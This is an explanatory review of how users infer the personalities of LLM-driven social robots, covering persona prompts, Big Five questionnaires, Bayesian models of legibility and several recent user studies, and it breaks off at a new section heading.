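# How Users Read a Robot's Personality, and the Debates over Safety, Deception and Governance of LLM-Driven Social Robots

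## What an LLM-driven robot's personality is and how users infer it

Social robots interact with people through speech, gesture or facial expression. They include companion robots and service robots, such as receptionists, waiters and language tutors. Many now speak through a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a conversation word by word. The developer writes instructions that describe a character for the model to play. Users normally never see these instructions, but they form an impression of the robot's personality from interacting with it.

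Using a language model to give a robot its personality is fairly new. *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robert, Alahmad and colleagues, 2020) covers 84 studies published between 2005 and 2017. The most common way of running the robot, used in 24 of them, was the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person controls the robot remotely while the participant believes it is acting by itself. With a language model, the robot's character now has to come through in sentences that nobody wrote beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether users read that character correctly and whether there is anything stable to read. They also disagree about whether giving a robot a character deceives people, what harm such robots can do, and who should set limits on them.

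### From microphone to gesture

*Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) describes a small 3D-printed humanoid of the same name and includes its whole prompt, which makes a single exchange easy to follow. The user presses a button and talks. A microphone records until the user has been silent for at least a second, and Google's speech-to-text service turns the recording into text. Software adds that text to a running transcript and sends the whole transcript to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a reply and one of five labels: greeting, happy, sad, serious or dance. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud in a deliberately robotic voice. The label goes to a small controller in the robot's body, which runs the matching gesture from stored joint angles, with some random variation so that it looks less stiff.

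The designer specifies the robot's character, or persona, at the top of the transcript, in the system prompt. This is the set of standing written instructions that the model receives with every turn, and it is all the transcript holds before the user speaks. Botson's system prompt is a little over a hundred words long and contains little description of character. It gives a name and a role ("a helpful assistant"), includes a note that the transcription may contain errors, caps replies at 30 words and lists the five labels.

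In *PACE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Ameca, a humanoid robot with a highly mobile face, first interviews the user for about four and a half minutes, using five fixed questions and improvised follow-ups. A language model converts the answers into a structured profile of traits, values, motives and if-then rules, and software compiles the profile into a system prompt. The paper's worked example is an "Albert Einstein" persona with very high openness and moderate-to-low extraversion. One of its rules is that when accepted authority conflicts with independent reasoning, the robot should "remain courteous but intellectually stubborn".

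Matching a robot's movements to its words is a separate engineering problem, and teams solve it in different ways. On Ameca, a second model reads each reply and picks one of seven emotion categories, and the robot plays the corresponding facial animation while its lips follow the speech. The system in *RoboGesture* (2026) generates a humanoid's gestures from the synthesised speech itself. Other robots use movements that designers chose by hand for each persona. Some newer designs also automate other decisions. The framework in *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* (2026) has components that decide whether the robot should consult a memory, search online or start talking unprompted. A robot that starts conversations may well seem outgoing to people even if its system prompt doesn't mention that trait.

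Users' impression of a robot depends on more than its language model. In a pilot test, Abu-raddaha and colleagues had six people work on a crossword with Botson and with a voice-only version of ChatGPT that used the same model. Participants rated the voice-only assistant 4.33 out of 5 for helpfulness and Botson 2.83, saying the assistant's conversation flowed better and its voice sounded more natural. Six people is a very small sample, and the button press also annoyed some of them.

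### Persona, perceived personality and behavioural disposition

"The robot's personality" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument in this field comes from confusing them. The persona is what the designer wrote. The perceived personality is the set of traits a user attributes to the robot, whether or not the designer intended them. The behavioural disposition is how the robot tends to act across situations, which may differ from how it describes itself when asked.

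Suppose a designer specifies a patient robot, but the model gives terse replies whenever a user repeats a question for the third time. A user who calls the robot impatient is describing its disposition correctly, but not the persona the designer specified. The user's answer is an error only if the researcher treats the specified persona as the correct answer.

In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) define artificial personality as a machine's relatively stable patterns of behaviour, which designers can shape and which give users the impression of an individual. They leave out experience, which a definition of human personality would include, because they do not want to assume that machines are conscious. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that use other language models as readers to estimate the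 traits a reader would perceive in a model's utterances, and it explicitly leaves aside any "true" personality. That caution is sensible, since some researchers doubt that a language model has a stable disposition.

In robot experiments, the persona is usually easy to find. As groundwork for an eight-part prompt template, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) examined ten recent studies of LLM-driven robots in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* and found that nine defined the robot's identity in the prompt. The perceived personality is harder to determine because researchers have to ask the users.

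### Asking users what the robot is like

Researchers mostly ask about personality in terms of the Big Five, the standard trait model in human psychology. More than 89% of the articles that Robert and colleagues reviewed measured at least one of the five traits, in the robot or in the user. A common short questionnaire is the *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* (TIPI), which Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann published in 2003. Respondents rate ten pairs of adjectives, each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

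| Trait | What it covers | Item that raises the score | Item that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Being assertive, outgoing, talkative | Extraverted, enthusiastic | Reserved, quiet |
| Agreeableness | Being cooperative and friendly | Sympathetic, warm | Critical, quarrelsome |
| Conscientiousness | Being careful and deliberate | Dependable, self-disciplined | Disorganized, careless |
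| Emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) | Being calm, secure, self-confident | Calm, emotionally stable | Anxious, easily upset |
| Openness to experience | Being imaginative, curious, broad-minded | Open to new experiences, complex | Conventional, uncreative |

Each trait score is the average of its two items after the second item's scale is reversed, as in the ready-made version on PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological tests. The original form opens with "I see myself as". When participants fill it in about a robot, they are no longer describing themselves, so the scores measure only the personality they perceive in the robot.

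*Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025) compared an agreeable and a snarky version of a robot art teacher. The researchers prompted an open-source language model to play each persona and installed it in a child-sized humanoid that tried to guess what participants were drawing. The 63 participants rated the agreeable robot 4.70 for agreeableness and the snarky one 2.70. They also rated the agreeable robot far higher for emotional stability (5.33 against 3.45), although the researchers had meant to vary only agreeableness. This is spillover, where a change in one designed trait moves the ratings of another. The two robots also had different body language, with a thumbs-up for one and a facepalm for the other. But the words alone seem to have been enough, since people who only read a text chat with each persona rated the two at least as far apart on agreeableness (5.00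 against 2.38).

It is less clear that the Big Five are the right traits for describing a machine. Dregger and colleagues ran three experiments on conversational agents, with 395 participants in all, and tested whether ratings that should correlate did. In the third experiment, a standard human questionnaire, the BFI-2, gave unreliable scores and no interpretable pattern of traits. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to machines. Extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension, although every study in the earlier robot review that used the Big Five had measured it. Dregger and colleagues are promoting their own questionnaire, and their agents were not robots with bodies, but they also cite work by Zierahn and co-authors that found a similar problem. In that work, Big Five questionnaires rewritten for language models had sensible individual items, yet the expected five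 traits did not appear in the data. A robot's TIPI score is best read as a summary of someone's impression of it, in terms developed to describe people.

### Why people find a character in a machine

People form such impressions even of machines that nobody designed to have a character. Dregger and colleagues mention a survey by a robot vacuum manufacturer in which over half of 8,000 owners had named their machine, and 63% of them said it had a personality. The sample was not representative.

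Anthropomorphism is the general term for attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) separates it from humanlikeness. Humanlikeness is a property of the machine, such as a face or a voice, while anthropomorphism happens in the user's mind, where a designer can influence it but not control it. *Extroversion-Introversion Design of Social Robots* (Oberhofer, Seeber and Waizenegger, 2026) sets out the usual psychological account of its causes, which comes from Epley and co-authors. In this account, people anthropomorphize because they know more about humans than about any other kind of agent and so draw on that knowledge first, because imagining intentions helps them predict what an unfamiliar thing will do, and because they want company.

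A related theory from the 1990s, "computers are social actors" (CASA), holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it. In the classic experiment, by Clifford Nass and co-workers, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating, as if they were being polite to it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a direct replication that found no such politeness. One possible explanation is that the response fades as a technology becomes familiar. Social robots are still new to most people, and they also talk and move, so people probably do respond to them socially, but the replication is a reason not to treat this response as universal.

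Personality cues can also change how much of a mind people see in a robot. Oberhofer and colleagues showed 401 online workers an animated video of a team meeting that included either an extraverted or an introverted robot. Viewers anthropomorphised the extraverted robot more, credited it with more capacity to plan and to feel, thought it more empathetic, and reported more satisfaction with the task. They didn't meet a real robot, so the size of the effect in a home is unknown. If the effect holds there, giving a robot a livelier manner would also lead users to see more of a mind in it.

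### Legibility, from reaching hands to traits

Users will almost certainly read some personality into a robot. Whether they read the right one depends on its legibility, a term that entered robotics through the study of movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) wanted robots whose intentions a human co-worker could see. The term comes from handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the page, but fall back on habit in a diary.

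Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Predictable motion is motion that matches what the observer would expect, given the goal. Legibility therefore depends on inferring the goal from the motion, and predictability on inferring the motion from the goal. The two can conflict. When a robot hand reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side, an observer would expect a straight path, but the first half of that path fits either object. If the hand swings wide, away from the other object, the observer knows the target almost at once, even though the path looks odd.

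The observer's reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every candidate goal and scaling the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is the prior, what the observer believed before the hand moved. The other factor is the likelihood, how probable this movement would be if that were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, and that a path becomes exponentially less probable as it becomes less efficient. A detour that would be inefficient on the way to the left-hand object is then strong evidence for the right-hand one. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures legibility as the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's actual goal, with extra weight on the early part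 of the movement. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, however, motion exaggerated too far from the expected path left people confused and less confident about what the robot was doing.

The same rule works for character:

P(trait | cues) ∝ P(cues | trait) × P(trait)

A cue is any observable feature from which a user infers a trait, such as wording, tone of voice, a gesture or the shape of the head. A robot's trait is legible if a user who has seen the cues assigns it a high probability. Legibility conflicts with predictability here too, because people would expect a polite, useful answer from a robot of almost any temperament, so such an answer reveals very little about this robot's own.

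Both the right answer and the likelihood are harder to define for a trait, though. A reaching robot's goal is stored in its planner, so there is a fact for the observer to get right. For a trait, the right answer may be the persona or the behavioural disposition, and the researcher has to choose. Observers can roughly predict how a hand moves towards a cup by assuming it moves efficiently, but there is no comparable theory of how often a warm-hearted robot gives a short answer. Users estimate that probability themselves, mostly from experience with people.

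### Good cues and cues that people use

Egon Brunswik's lens model, from mid-century psychology, can be used to examine how accurately users infer a robot's personality. As *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* explains it, observers use several uncertain cues to form a single judgement about something they cannot see directly. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is actually related to the hidden trait, and cue utilisation is how much weight observers give that cue. Judgements are accurate when the two match.

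Users can misread a robot's personality by relying on a cue that isn't valid or by overlooking one that is. A long pause before an answer may suggest reluctance in a person, but in a robot it may only mean a slow network connection, so it isn't a valid cue to reluctance. A robot that agrees with everything its user proposes does give a valid cue to its personality, but the user may notice only that the conversation is pleasant.

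Psychologists use correlations to measure how well a cue reflects someone's personality and how much observers rely on it. In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, validity is the correlation between a cue and people's ratings of their own personality, and utilisation is the correlation between the cue and other people's judgements of them. Observers used more cues in face-to-face conversation than in online chat, particularly when judging agreeableness and conscientiousness. They used few cues in either setting when judging neuroticism. A robot with a body presumably gives users more cues than a chatbot does, which could help or mislead them. Applying this method to a robot requires a substitute for the self-rating. The robot's description of itself is a poor one, because the same prompt shapes both that description and the robot's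 behaviour.

A related theory, the Realistic Accuracy Model, splits the process into stages, which *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) lists as relevance, availability, detection and utilisation. The robot must do something relevant to the trait, and the user must be able to observe it, notice it and interpret it correctly. One of Botson's six test users sometimes failed at the last stage, because they saw the gestures but could not always tell what they meant.

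A robot's words seem to influence users' judgements of its personality more than other cues do. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), a language model generated the speech and movement of extraverted and introverted on-screen characters, and participants judged their personalities. Between 60% and 63% of participants named verbal cues as the main influence on their judgement, and 15% to 20% named nonverbal ones. People can't always identify what influenced them, and a robot in the room may draw more attention to its body than a figure on a screen does. Still, the result fits the text-only readings of the snarky art teacher.

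### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. A robot has a round face and large eyes, but its system prompt specifies a blunt character. Because of the face, a new user puts the probability that the robot is blunt at only 30%.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a robot is blunt, and the robot then gives a curt answer. The user thinks a blunt robot would answer curtly 60% of the time and any other robot 40% of the time, since short answers are common from machines. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is blunt rises to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 39%. The user has the right evidence and has reasoned correctly, but still thinks the robot is probably not blunt.

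Repeated curt answers raise the user's estimate slowly. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so three independent ones multiply them by about 3.4, which raises the estimate from 30% to 59%.

Suppose instead that the robot insults the user. A blunt robot might do that in half of such conversations, and any other robot in 2% of them. The insult multiplies the odds that the robot is blunt by 25, raising the user's estimate from 30% to about 91%. It would take roughly eight curt answers to raise it as much. When Ashok and colleagues asked groups of robotics researchers whether users can recognise a robot's personality, one group wrote, "subtleties are not clear, extremes are clear". This arithmetic may be one reason, and it gives designers who want users to recognise a trait an incentive to exaggerate it.

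The slow case depends on the answers being independent evidence. Botson's prompt caps every reply at 30 words to stop the model from lecturing. A cap like that makes every answer curt, whatever the robot's temperament, so a user who counts each one as new evidence will grow more confident that the robot is blunt without good reason. A user who knew about the cap would expect short answers from both a blunt robot and a gentle one, and would stay at 30%.

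## The case that users can read a robot's personality

People use what they know of each other's personalities to predict behaviour. They expect a careful colleague to double-check a booking, for example. Many robotics researchers want a robot's personality to work the same way, as part of its interface. *A Systematic Review of the Personality of Robot* (Mou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) advises designers to make a robot's gaze, gestures and voice self-explanatory, so that users can predict what it will do.

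Personality could also help people tell robots apart. Two robots of the same model look identical, so a user who shares a room with both needs another way to distinguish them. Personality might also make robots easier to work with. Robert and colleagues found that people are more willing to deal with a robot whose manner suits its job, such as an outgoing robot in health care. But users can only predict what a robot will do from its personality if they read that personality correctly. If they mistake a careful robot for a slow one, they will have the wrong expectations of it.

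### From scripted robots to prompted personas

Before language models, designers conveyed personality mostly through movement and sound. Of the 40 studies that Mou and colleagues reviewed, published between 2006 and 2018, 23 used movement, 17 used features of the voice and 15 used wording. In one of them, Lee and colleagues gave Sony's robot dog, AIBO, an extraverted voice and an introverted one. The extraverted voice was higher (140 Hz versus 84 Hz), more varied in pitch (a range of 40 Hz versus 16 Hz), faster (216 words a minute versus 184) and louder (volume level 3 versus level 1).

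Gestures can have a similar effect. In *MuMMER*, Foster, Craenen and colleagues (2019) describe a robot guide for a Finnish shopping mall, where noise can drown out speech. In their experiments, changing the size and speed of the robot's gestures changed how extraverted and how neurotic people thought it was.

A designer can make a robot seem extraverted by varying its behaviour and voice, which Robert and colleagues count among the most consistent findings in the older research. There was much less evidence for other traits. Extraversion is easy to display, since a designer only has to make the robot louder or widen its gestures, but it was less clear how an open-minded robot should behave. Oberhofer and colleagues add a practical reason for studying extraversion. An introverted robot can do its job as well as an extraverted one, whereas no one would knowingly put a disorganised, uncooperative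 or emotionally unstable robot on a team.

Language models made it easier to test the other traits. Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues note in *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience* (2025) that earlier teams produced a robot's lines with fixed rules, by hand or through crowd workers, methods that were hard to scale. A designer can now prompt a model in one sentence to write lines for a neurotic robot.

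### Two robots with opposite traits

The most direct test of whether people can read such personas is *M2HRI* (Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used two NAO robots, a small humanoid model common in this research. Each robot's personality is a list of five numbers from 1 to 5, one for each Big Five trait. Software turns the numbers into descriptions in the robot's system prompt. A value of 1 or 5 produces a strong phrase such as "extremely outgoing", 2 or 4 produces a milder one, and the neutral 3 adds nothing. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then chooses what the robot says and which of its available movements it makes.

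For each trait, the researchers set one robot to 5 and the other to 1, leaving both at 3 on the other traits. They filmed the robots talking with a person about a topic chosen to bring out the trait. They recruited 105 people online and divided them into seven groups of 15. Five groups each watched the video for one trait, and the other two took part in experiments on memory and turn-taking. A session lasted about ten minutes, including the questionnaire. Because the videos were recorded, everyone in a group judged the same behaviour.

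Viewers had to identify which robot had more of the trait, and the researchers put the chance of guessing correctly at one in three. Viewers also rated, from 1 to 5, how clearly the two personalities differed and how consistent each robot was. The "compatible true rates" below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts, and show roughly how high or low the success rate could be among viewers in general.

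| Trait | Topic | Correct answers | Compatible true rates | Personalities differed | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Unconventional hobbies | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 70–99% | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Extraversion | Meeting new people | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 70–99% | 4.47 | 4.33 |
| Agreeableness | Feedback on a podcast idea | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 62–96% | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Neuroticism | Losing a pet | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 62–96% | 4.80 | 4.87 |
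| Conscientiousness | Studying for an exam or going to a party | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 42–85% | 3.53 | 4.13 |

These results support the view that users can read a robot's persona. Viewers judged all five traits more accurately than chance, including openness, which designers of scripted robots had found hard to express. They also rated the robots as consistent in every video, although staying consistent is easy in a few minutes of conversation on one topic.

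Conscientiousness was the exception. The average rating for how clearly the personalities differed was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 3, and viewers disagreed far more about this trait than about the others. Hasan and colleagues explain that people show conscientiousness mainly through what they do over time to reach a goal, and much less through their conversational style. That seems right, since viewers can hear a robot say that it would rather study than go to a party but never see whether it studies.

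A trait that viewers could recognise didn't always make the conversation more engaging. Engagement ratings were clearly above neutral for openness (4.40), neuroticism (4.33) and agreeableness (4.13), but not for extraversion (3.40) or conscientiousness (3.33).

### What 15 viewers can establish

If all 15 viewers had been guessing, ten or more would have been right less than 1% of the time, so the viewers did pick up something about conscientiousness. But the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42%, which would mean most people get the answer wrong, to about 85%, which would make conscientiousness about as easy to recognise as agreeableness seemed to be.

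The recognition scores alone don't establish that conscientiousness is harder to recognise than extraversion, because a gap as large as 14 against 10 would turn up about one time in six if the two were equally easy. The ratings of how clearly the personalities differed are better evidence, because conscientiousness scored almost a full point below the next lowest trait.

Another limit is that everyone in a group watched the same recording, so each row of the table rests on 15 opinions of one conversation. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so another recording made with the same prompts might have been clearer or more confusing. The intervals in the table don't account for that variation, and showing the same recordings to more viewers wouldn't reveal it.

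### Memory and turn-taking

Using personality to predict a robot's behaviour makes most sense if the robot acts like the same individual from day to day. M2HRI therefore gives each robot its own long-term memory, with one store for facts about the user and another for past events. To test this memory, Hasan and colleagues filmed the robots recalling and using a person's preferences, such as a favourite colour or food. They also made a second version with the long-term memory switched off, so the robots could draw only on the recent conversation.

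The same 15 people watched both versions. With memory on, they rated the robots about 2.5 points higher (out of 5) for accurate recall, 2.7 points higher for awareness of the user's preferences and 1 point higher for naturalness. The researchers describe the version without memory as impersonal, but not broken. The results support their claim that memory makes a robot seem more personal, but they didn't test whether it makes a robot's traits easier to recognise.

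The turn-taking experiment has a similar gap. A separate language model chose which robot should answer, taking each robot's personality into account, and viewers thought the conversation flowed better and had fewer interruptions than when each robot decided for itself. But the experiment didn't test a coordinating model that ignored personality, so it can't show whether knowing the robots' personalities helped.

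### A robot arm, with and without speech

A robot doesn't need a face or a voice to convey some traits. Nardelli, Landolfi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a universal concept of artificial personality*, gave personalities to a robotic arm, the Kinova Jaco2. Forty-eight people each played three live rounds of a game in which they and the arm took turns placing red and blue Lego blocks on a three-by-three board so that no two neighbouring blocks had the same colour.

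The researchers varied extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, combining two traits in each round. Personality affected how the arm moved and what it did. An extraverted arm made large, fast movements, while an introverted one sometimes hid its gripper behind itself. A disagreeable arm might take the person's turn, make a threatening movement, or open and close its gripper to tease them. A careless arm put blocks in the wrong place. The arm made only sounds for half of the participants and also spoke to the other half, using lines that GPT-4o wrote to fit the personality.

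After each round, participants rated the arm on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Trait rated | Silent arm: low version | Silent arm: high version | Speaking arm: low version | Speaking arm: high version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.60 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Agreeableness | 3.00 | 3.50 | 1.92 | 3.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.83 | 4.08 | 2.62 | 4.06 |

Participants distinguished the high and low versions of every trait, whether or not the arm spoke. Speech reliably changed how they saw only two of the six versions, making the extraverted arm seem more extraverted and the disagreeable arm seem much more disagreeable. In written comments, participants who played with the silent arm described its movements, while those who heard it speak wrote about social qualities such as arrogance or empathy.

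Conscientiousness, the hardest trait to see in the M2HRI videos, produced the widest gap in the silent game. This fits the explanation that people judge the trait from actions, since participants could watch the arm put a block in the right or wrong place. It's less clear that they were reading a personality. In their comments, people called the silent careless arm incompetent and said it made mistakes. When the arm could talk, they called it distracted and lazy, which suggests that its speech led them to see a misplaced block as a sign of attitude rather than a fault.

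The table also shows that telling two robots apart is different from recognising what either one is like. The silent extraverted arm scored 3.17, barely above the scale's midpoint of 3, and the silent disagreeable arm scored exactly 3. People could rank the two versions of each trait, but someone who met only the silent disagreeable arm might not have thought it disagreeable.

Changing one trait also affected how participants rated another. They rated the disagreeable speaking arm far less emotionally stable than the agreeable one (2.28 against 3.62), much as they had with the snarky art teacher. Among the silent arms, they rated the careless one less emotionally stable than the careful one (3.08 against 3.96).

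### One robot per person

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, ran a test that is closer to ordinary use, because each participant met only one robot. To learn what people expect of a robot by default, they first had 50 people watch a 15-second video in which a NAO introduced itself as a restaurant greeter, and then rate its personality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the viewers gave it 0.76 for conscientiousness and only 0.23 for neuroticism. The robot had done nothing careful in the video, so the high score mostly reflects what people assume about robots. That assumption is strong, and a few careless remarks may not be enough to change it.

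The researchers then designed three personas: a baseline that matched these expectations, one with high extraversion and one with high neuroticism. GPT-4o wrote a backstory for each persona that showed its traits without naming them. The backstory and a note on speaking style guided everything the robot said. When asked what it was thankful for, the neurotic robot began, "I'm, um, grateful for the support I get from my colleagues here". A person approved each line before the robot spoke it, and intervened at most once per 100 lines.

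The robot joined 66 people, one at a time, in three exercises meant to improve well-being, such as naming three good things. Afterwards, they rated its personality:

| Trait rated (0 to 1) | Baseline robot | High-extraversion robot | High-neuroticism robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Participants recognized both designed traits, even though each person rated only one robot. The extraverted robot received the highest ratings for extraversion, and the neurotic robot received the highest for neuroticism. Participants also rated the neurotic robot as less conscientious than the baseline, which the designers hadn't intended.

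The absolute scores matched the intended personas less closely. The researchers divided the scale into equal thirds, labelled low, moderate and high, and used the same labels to specify the personas. The robot designed to be high in neuroticism scored 0.40, near the bottom of the moderate band. Across the three robots and five traits, the average rating fell in the intended band for nine of the 15 settings. This is a rough measure, because the bands are arbitrary and a near miss counts as a miss, but it suggests that users detect the direction of a change in persona more reliably than the intended level.

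The robot's personality also affected how people felt about the interaction, which matters to researchers who see personality as an interface. Participants rated their experience with the extraverted robot 5.91 out of 7, compared with 4.88 for the neurotic robot and 4.70 for the baseline. They felt more positive and more in control after the exercises than before with both the extraverted and the neurotic robot. The baseline robot, which matched what people expect, produced no reliable improvement. Ten people described the neurotic robot as human-like.

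### Strong contrasts, seen briefly

These experiments give good evidence that people can detect a large difference in a robot's persona within minutes, but their designs made detection easier. Hasan and colleagues put both extremes of a trait in the same video and chose a topic to expose that trait. Every participant in the robot arm study met both the high and the low version of each trait over three rounds. Oberhofer and colleagues' viewers saw only one robot each, but it was plainly extraverted or introverted.

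The owner of a companion robot, by contrast, usually has only one robot and can't compare it with a robot of the opposite personality. Most of what the robot says will also have nothing to do with the trait in question. The owner does have much more time, which could help with a trait like conscientiousness. Robert and colleagues found no study in the older literature of how the effects of personality change over time, and the newer experiments on how people perceive these robots also relied on short sessions.

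A commercial robot is also unlikely to be as rude or anxious as the ones in these experiments. Its designer would probably choose a milder setting, such as a 4 for agreeableness in M2HRI's scheme. The software can produce such a robot, but Hasan and colleagues showed viewers only robots set to 1 or 5.

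## The case that users often misread a robot's personality

Sceptics doubt that users can read the milder personalities that commercial robots are likely to have, though they mostly accept that people can tell a very rude robot from a very kind one.

At a workshop on robot personas held by Ashok and colleagues at RO-MAN 2025, a conference on human-robot interaction, researchers doubted that users can accurately recognise a robot's personality. The 27 participants split into three groups of eight to ten. Each group discussed and completed one questionnaire together, rating 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and adding comments. The groups gave low ratings to the statement that users can accurately recognise a robot's personality. "Subtle cues are often missed," one group wrote. A group that thought only extremes were clear gave a neurotic Roomba (a robot vacuum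 cleaner) as an example of the exaggeration that might be needed.

The workshop's three group judgements are much weaker evidence than 27 separate opinions would be, because people in a discussion influence one another. Two of the organisers also took part as facilitators, and nobody there collected data from users. But most of the participants had worked in the field for at least five years, and experiments bear on several of the problems they raised. A robot's cues may be too weak to read, one trait may affect how users rate another, the robot's body may set the wrong expectations, and two users may read the same robot differently.

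### Weak cues

Bayes' rule also shows how much longer a trait takes to recognise as it becomes milder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average robot makes a kind remark in 50% of its replies and an agreeable robot does so in a proportion p of them. If the robot is in fact the agreeable one, each reply gives a careful observer, on average, this much evidence for it:

p × ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

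The observer needs a total of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) before the evidence favours the agreeable robot by ten to one. If p is 90%, each reply contributes 0.37, so the observer needs about six replies. If the designer chooses a milder character and p is only 55%, each reply contributes 0.005 and the observer needs about 460. Halving the difference in behaviour roughly quadruples the number of replies needed to recognise the trait.

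Some useful cues may also be outside the prompt's control. In *Personality Expression in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), crowd workers rated the personality of dialogue systems from text alone and from speech. They reliably perceived a trait combining extraversion and openness from the text, but needed features of speech to judge the other traits accurately. These features included speed, pauses between turns, fillers like "um" and the small sounds a listener makes to show attention. The prompt has little control over most of these in a robot like Botson, whose voice comes from a separate synthesiser.

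In the art teacher experiment, by contrast, people who only read a chat rated the two personas far apart on agreeableness, but one of those personas was openly snarky. The two findings are compatible if wording alone can convey an extreme trait but not a moderate one.

A moderate persona is also harder to produce. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) wrote instructions that set each of the Big Five traits to low, medium or high in a text chatbot running on GPT-4o. The model filled in a personality questionnaire under each of the 243 possible combinations. Every low or high setting produced a score in the intended third of the scale. The medium settings missed in 93 of 405 cases (about 23%), though never by more than half a point on a five-point scale. The scores come from the model's descriptions of itself, so they don't show how users would perceive the chatbot.

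Designers still have a reason to choose the medium setting. Rahman and Desai had 150 people each plan a day trip to New York with a low, medium or high version of the chatbot. People thought the medium version was more intelligent and likeable than either extreme. The comparison is rough because the researchers varied all five traits together, which made the low version disagreeable, careless and emotionally unstable at once. They also didn't ask users to rate the chatbot's traits. If the preference carries over to robots, though, the most popular personality may be hard for users to identify.

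### How one trait affects the rating of another

Weak cues leave users unsure, while spillover can make them confident about a trait the designer never specified. The snarky art teacher experiment, which Becker and colleagues ran at the University of Hamburg, shows how large this effect can be.

Each person played 12 rounds of the drawing game with only one version of the robot, called NICO. They had 30 seconds for each drawing and could chat afterwards. Both versions used the same kind of image-recognition network to guess, and average scores did not differ reliably (6.60 with the agreeable robot and 6.39 with the snarky one). Before the laboratory experiment, 66 other people had each read a chat in which one of the two personas tried to guess a word.

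| Rating | Chat: agreeable | Chat: snarky | Robot: agreeable | Robot: snarky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 2.38 | 4.70 | 2.70 |
| Emotional stability (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 3.45 |
| Conscientiousness (1 to 7) | 5.50 | 4.33 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | Not measured | Not measured | 3.80 | 2.48 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | Not measured | Not measured | 3.57 | 3.14 |

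Participants clearly recognised the trait that the researchers had changed. If one person who met the agreeable robot and one who met the snarky robot were picked at random, the first would have given the higher agreeableness rating about 87% of the time, counting ties as half. But ratings of emotional stability, which the researchers had not meant to change, differed almost as much (1.88 points, against 2.00 for agreeableness).

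People who only read the chat also judged the snarky persona unstable, so the robot's angry face and facepalm can't fully explain that impression, though they may well have contributed to it. Those readers also thought the snarky persona less conscientious, but people who played the drawing game with the robot did not. Becker and colleagues point out that the snarky chatbot hindered the guessing game. In the laboratory, participants could watch both robots do about equally well at the task. Seeing what a robot does may therefore limit spillover, at least for some traits.

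### When a pleasant manner looks like safety

The difference in perceived safety is smaller and less certain than the others. In the same random pairing, the person who met the agreeable robot gave the higher safety rating about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers compared five scales from the same questionnaire, and this result (p = 0.039) would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. People used the safety scale to rate how anxious or relaxed they felt, so it doesn't directly measure what harm they expected.

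The result would still matter if it held up, because the two robots had the same body. A friendlier system prompt doesn't help a robot stop before it hits someone or make its medical advice sounder. A user who relaxes around a pleasant robot may stand closer to it or check its advice less often, despite having learned nothing about the risk. A manufacturer can also make a robot friendlier by editing a few sentences, which is much cheaper than making it safer.

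There is some reason to expect the effect elsewhere. *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people used their feelings about a robot to judge whether it was comfortable, safe and socially appropriate. People also saw robots that gave them pleasant feelings as more sociable and competent. Users might also make the opposite mistake and avoid a blunt robot that has better safeguards than a charming one.

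### Whether spillover is an error

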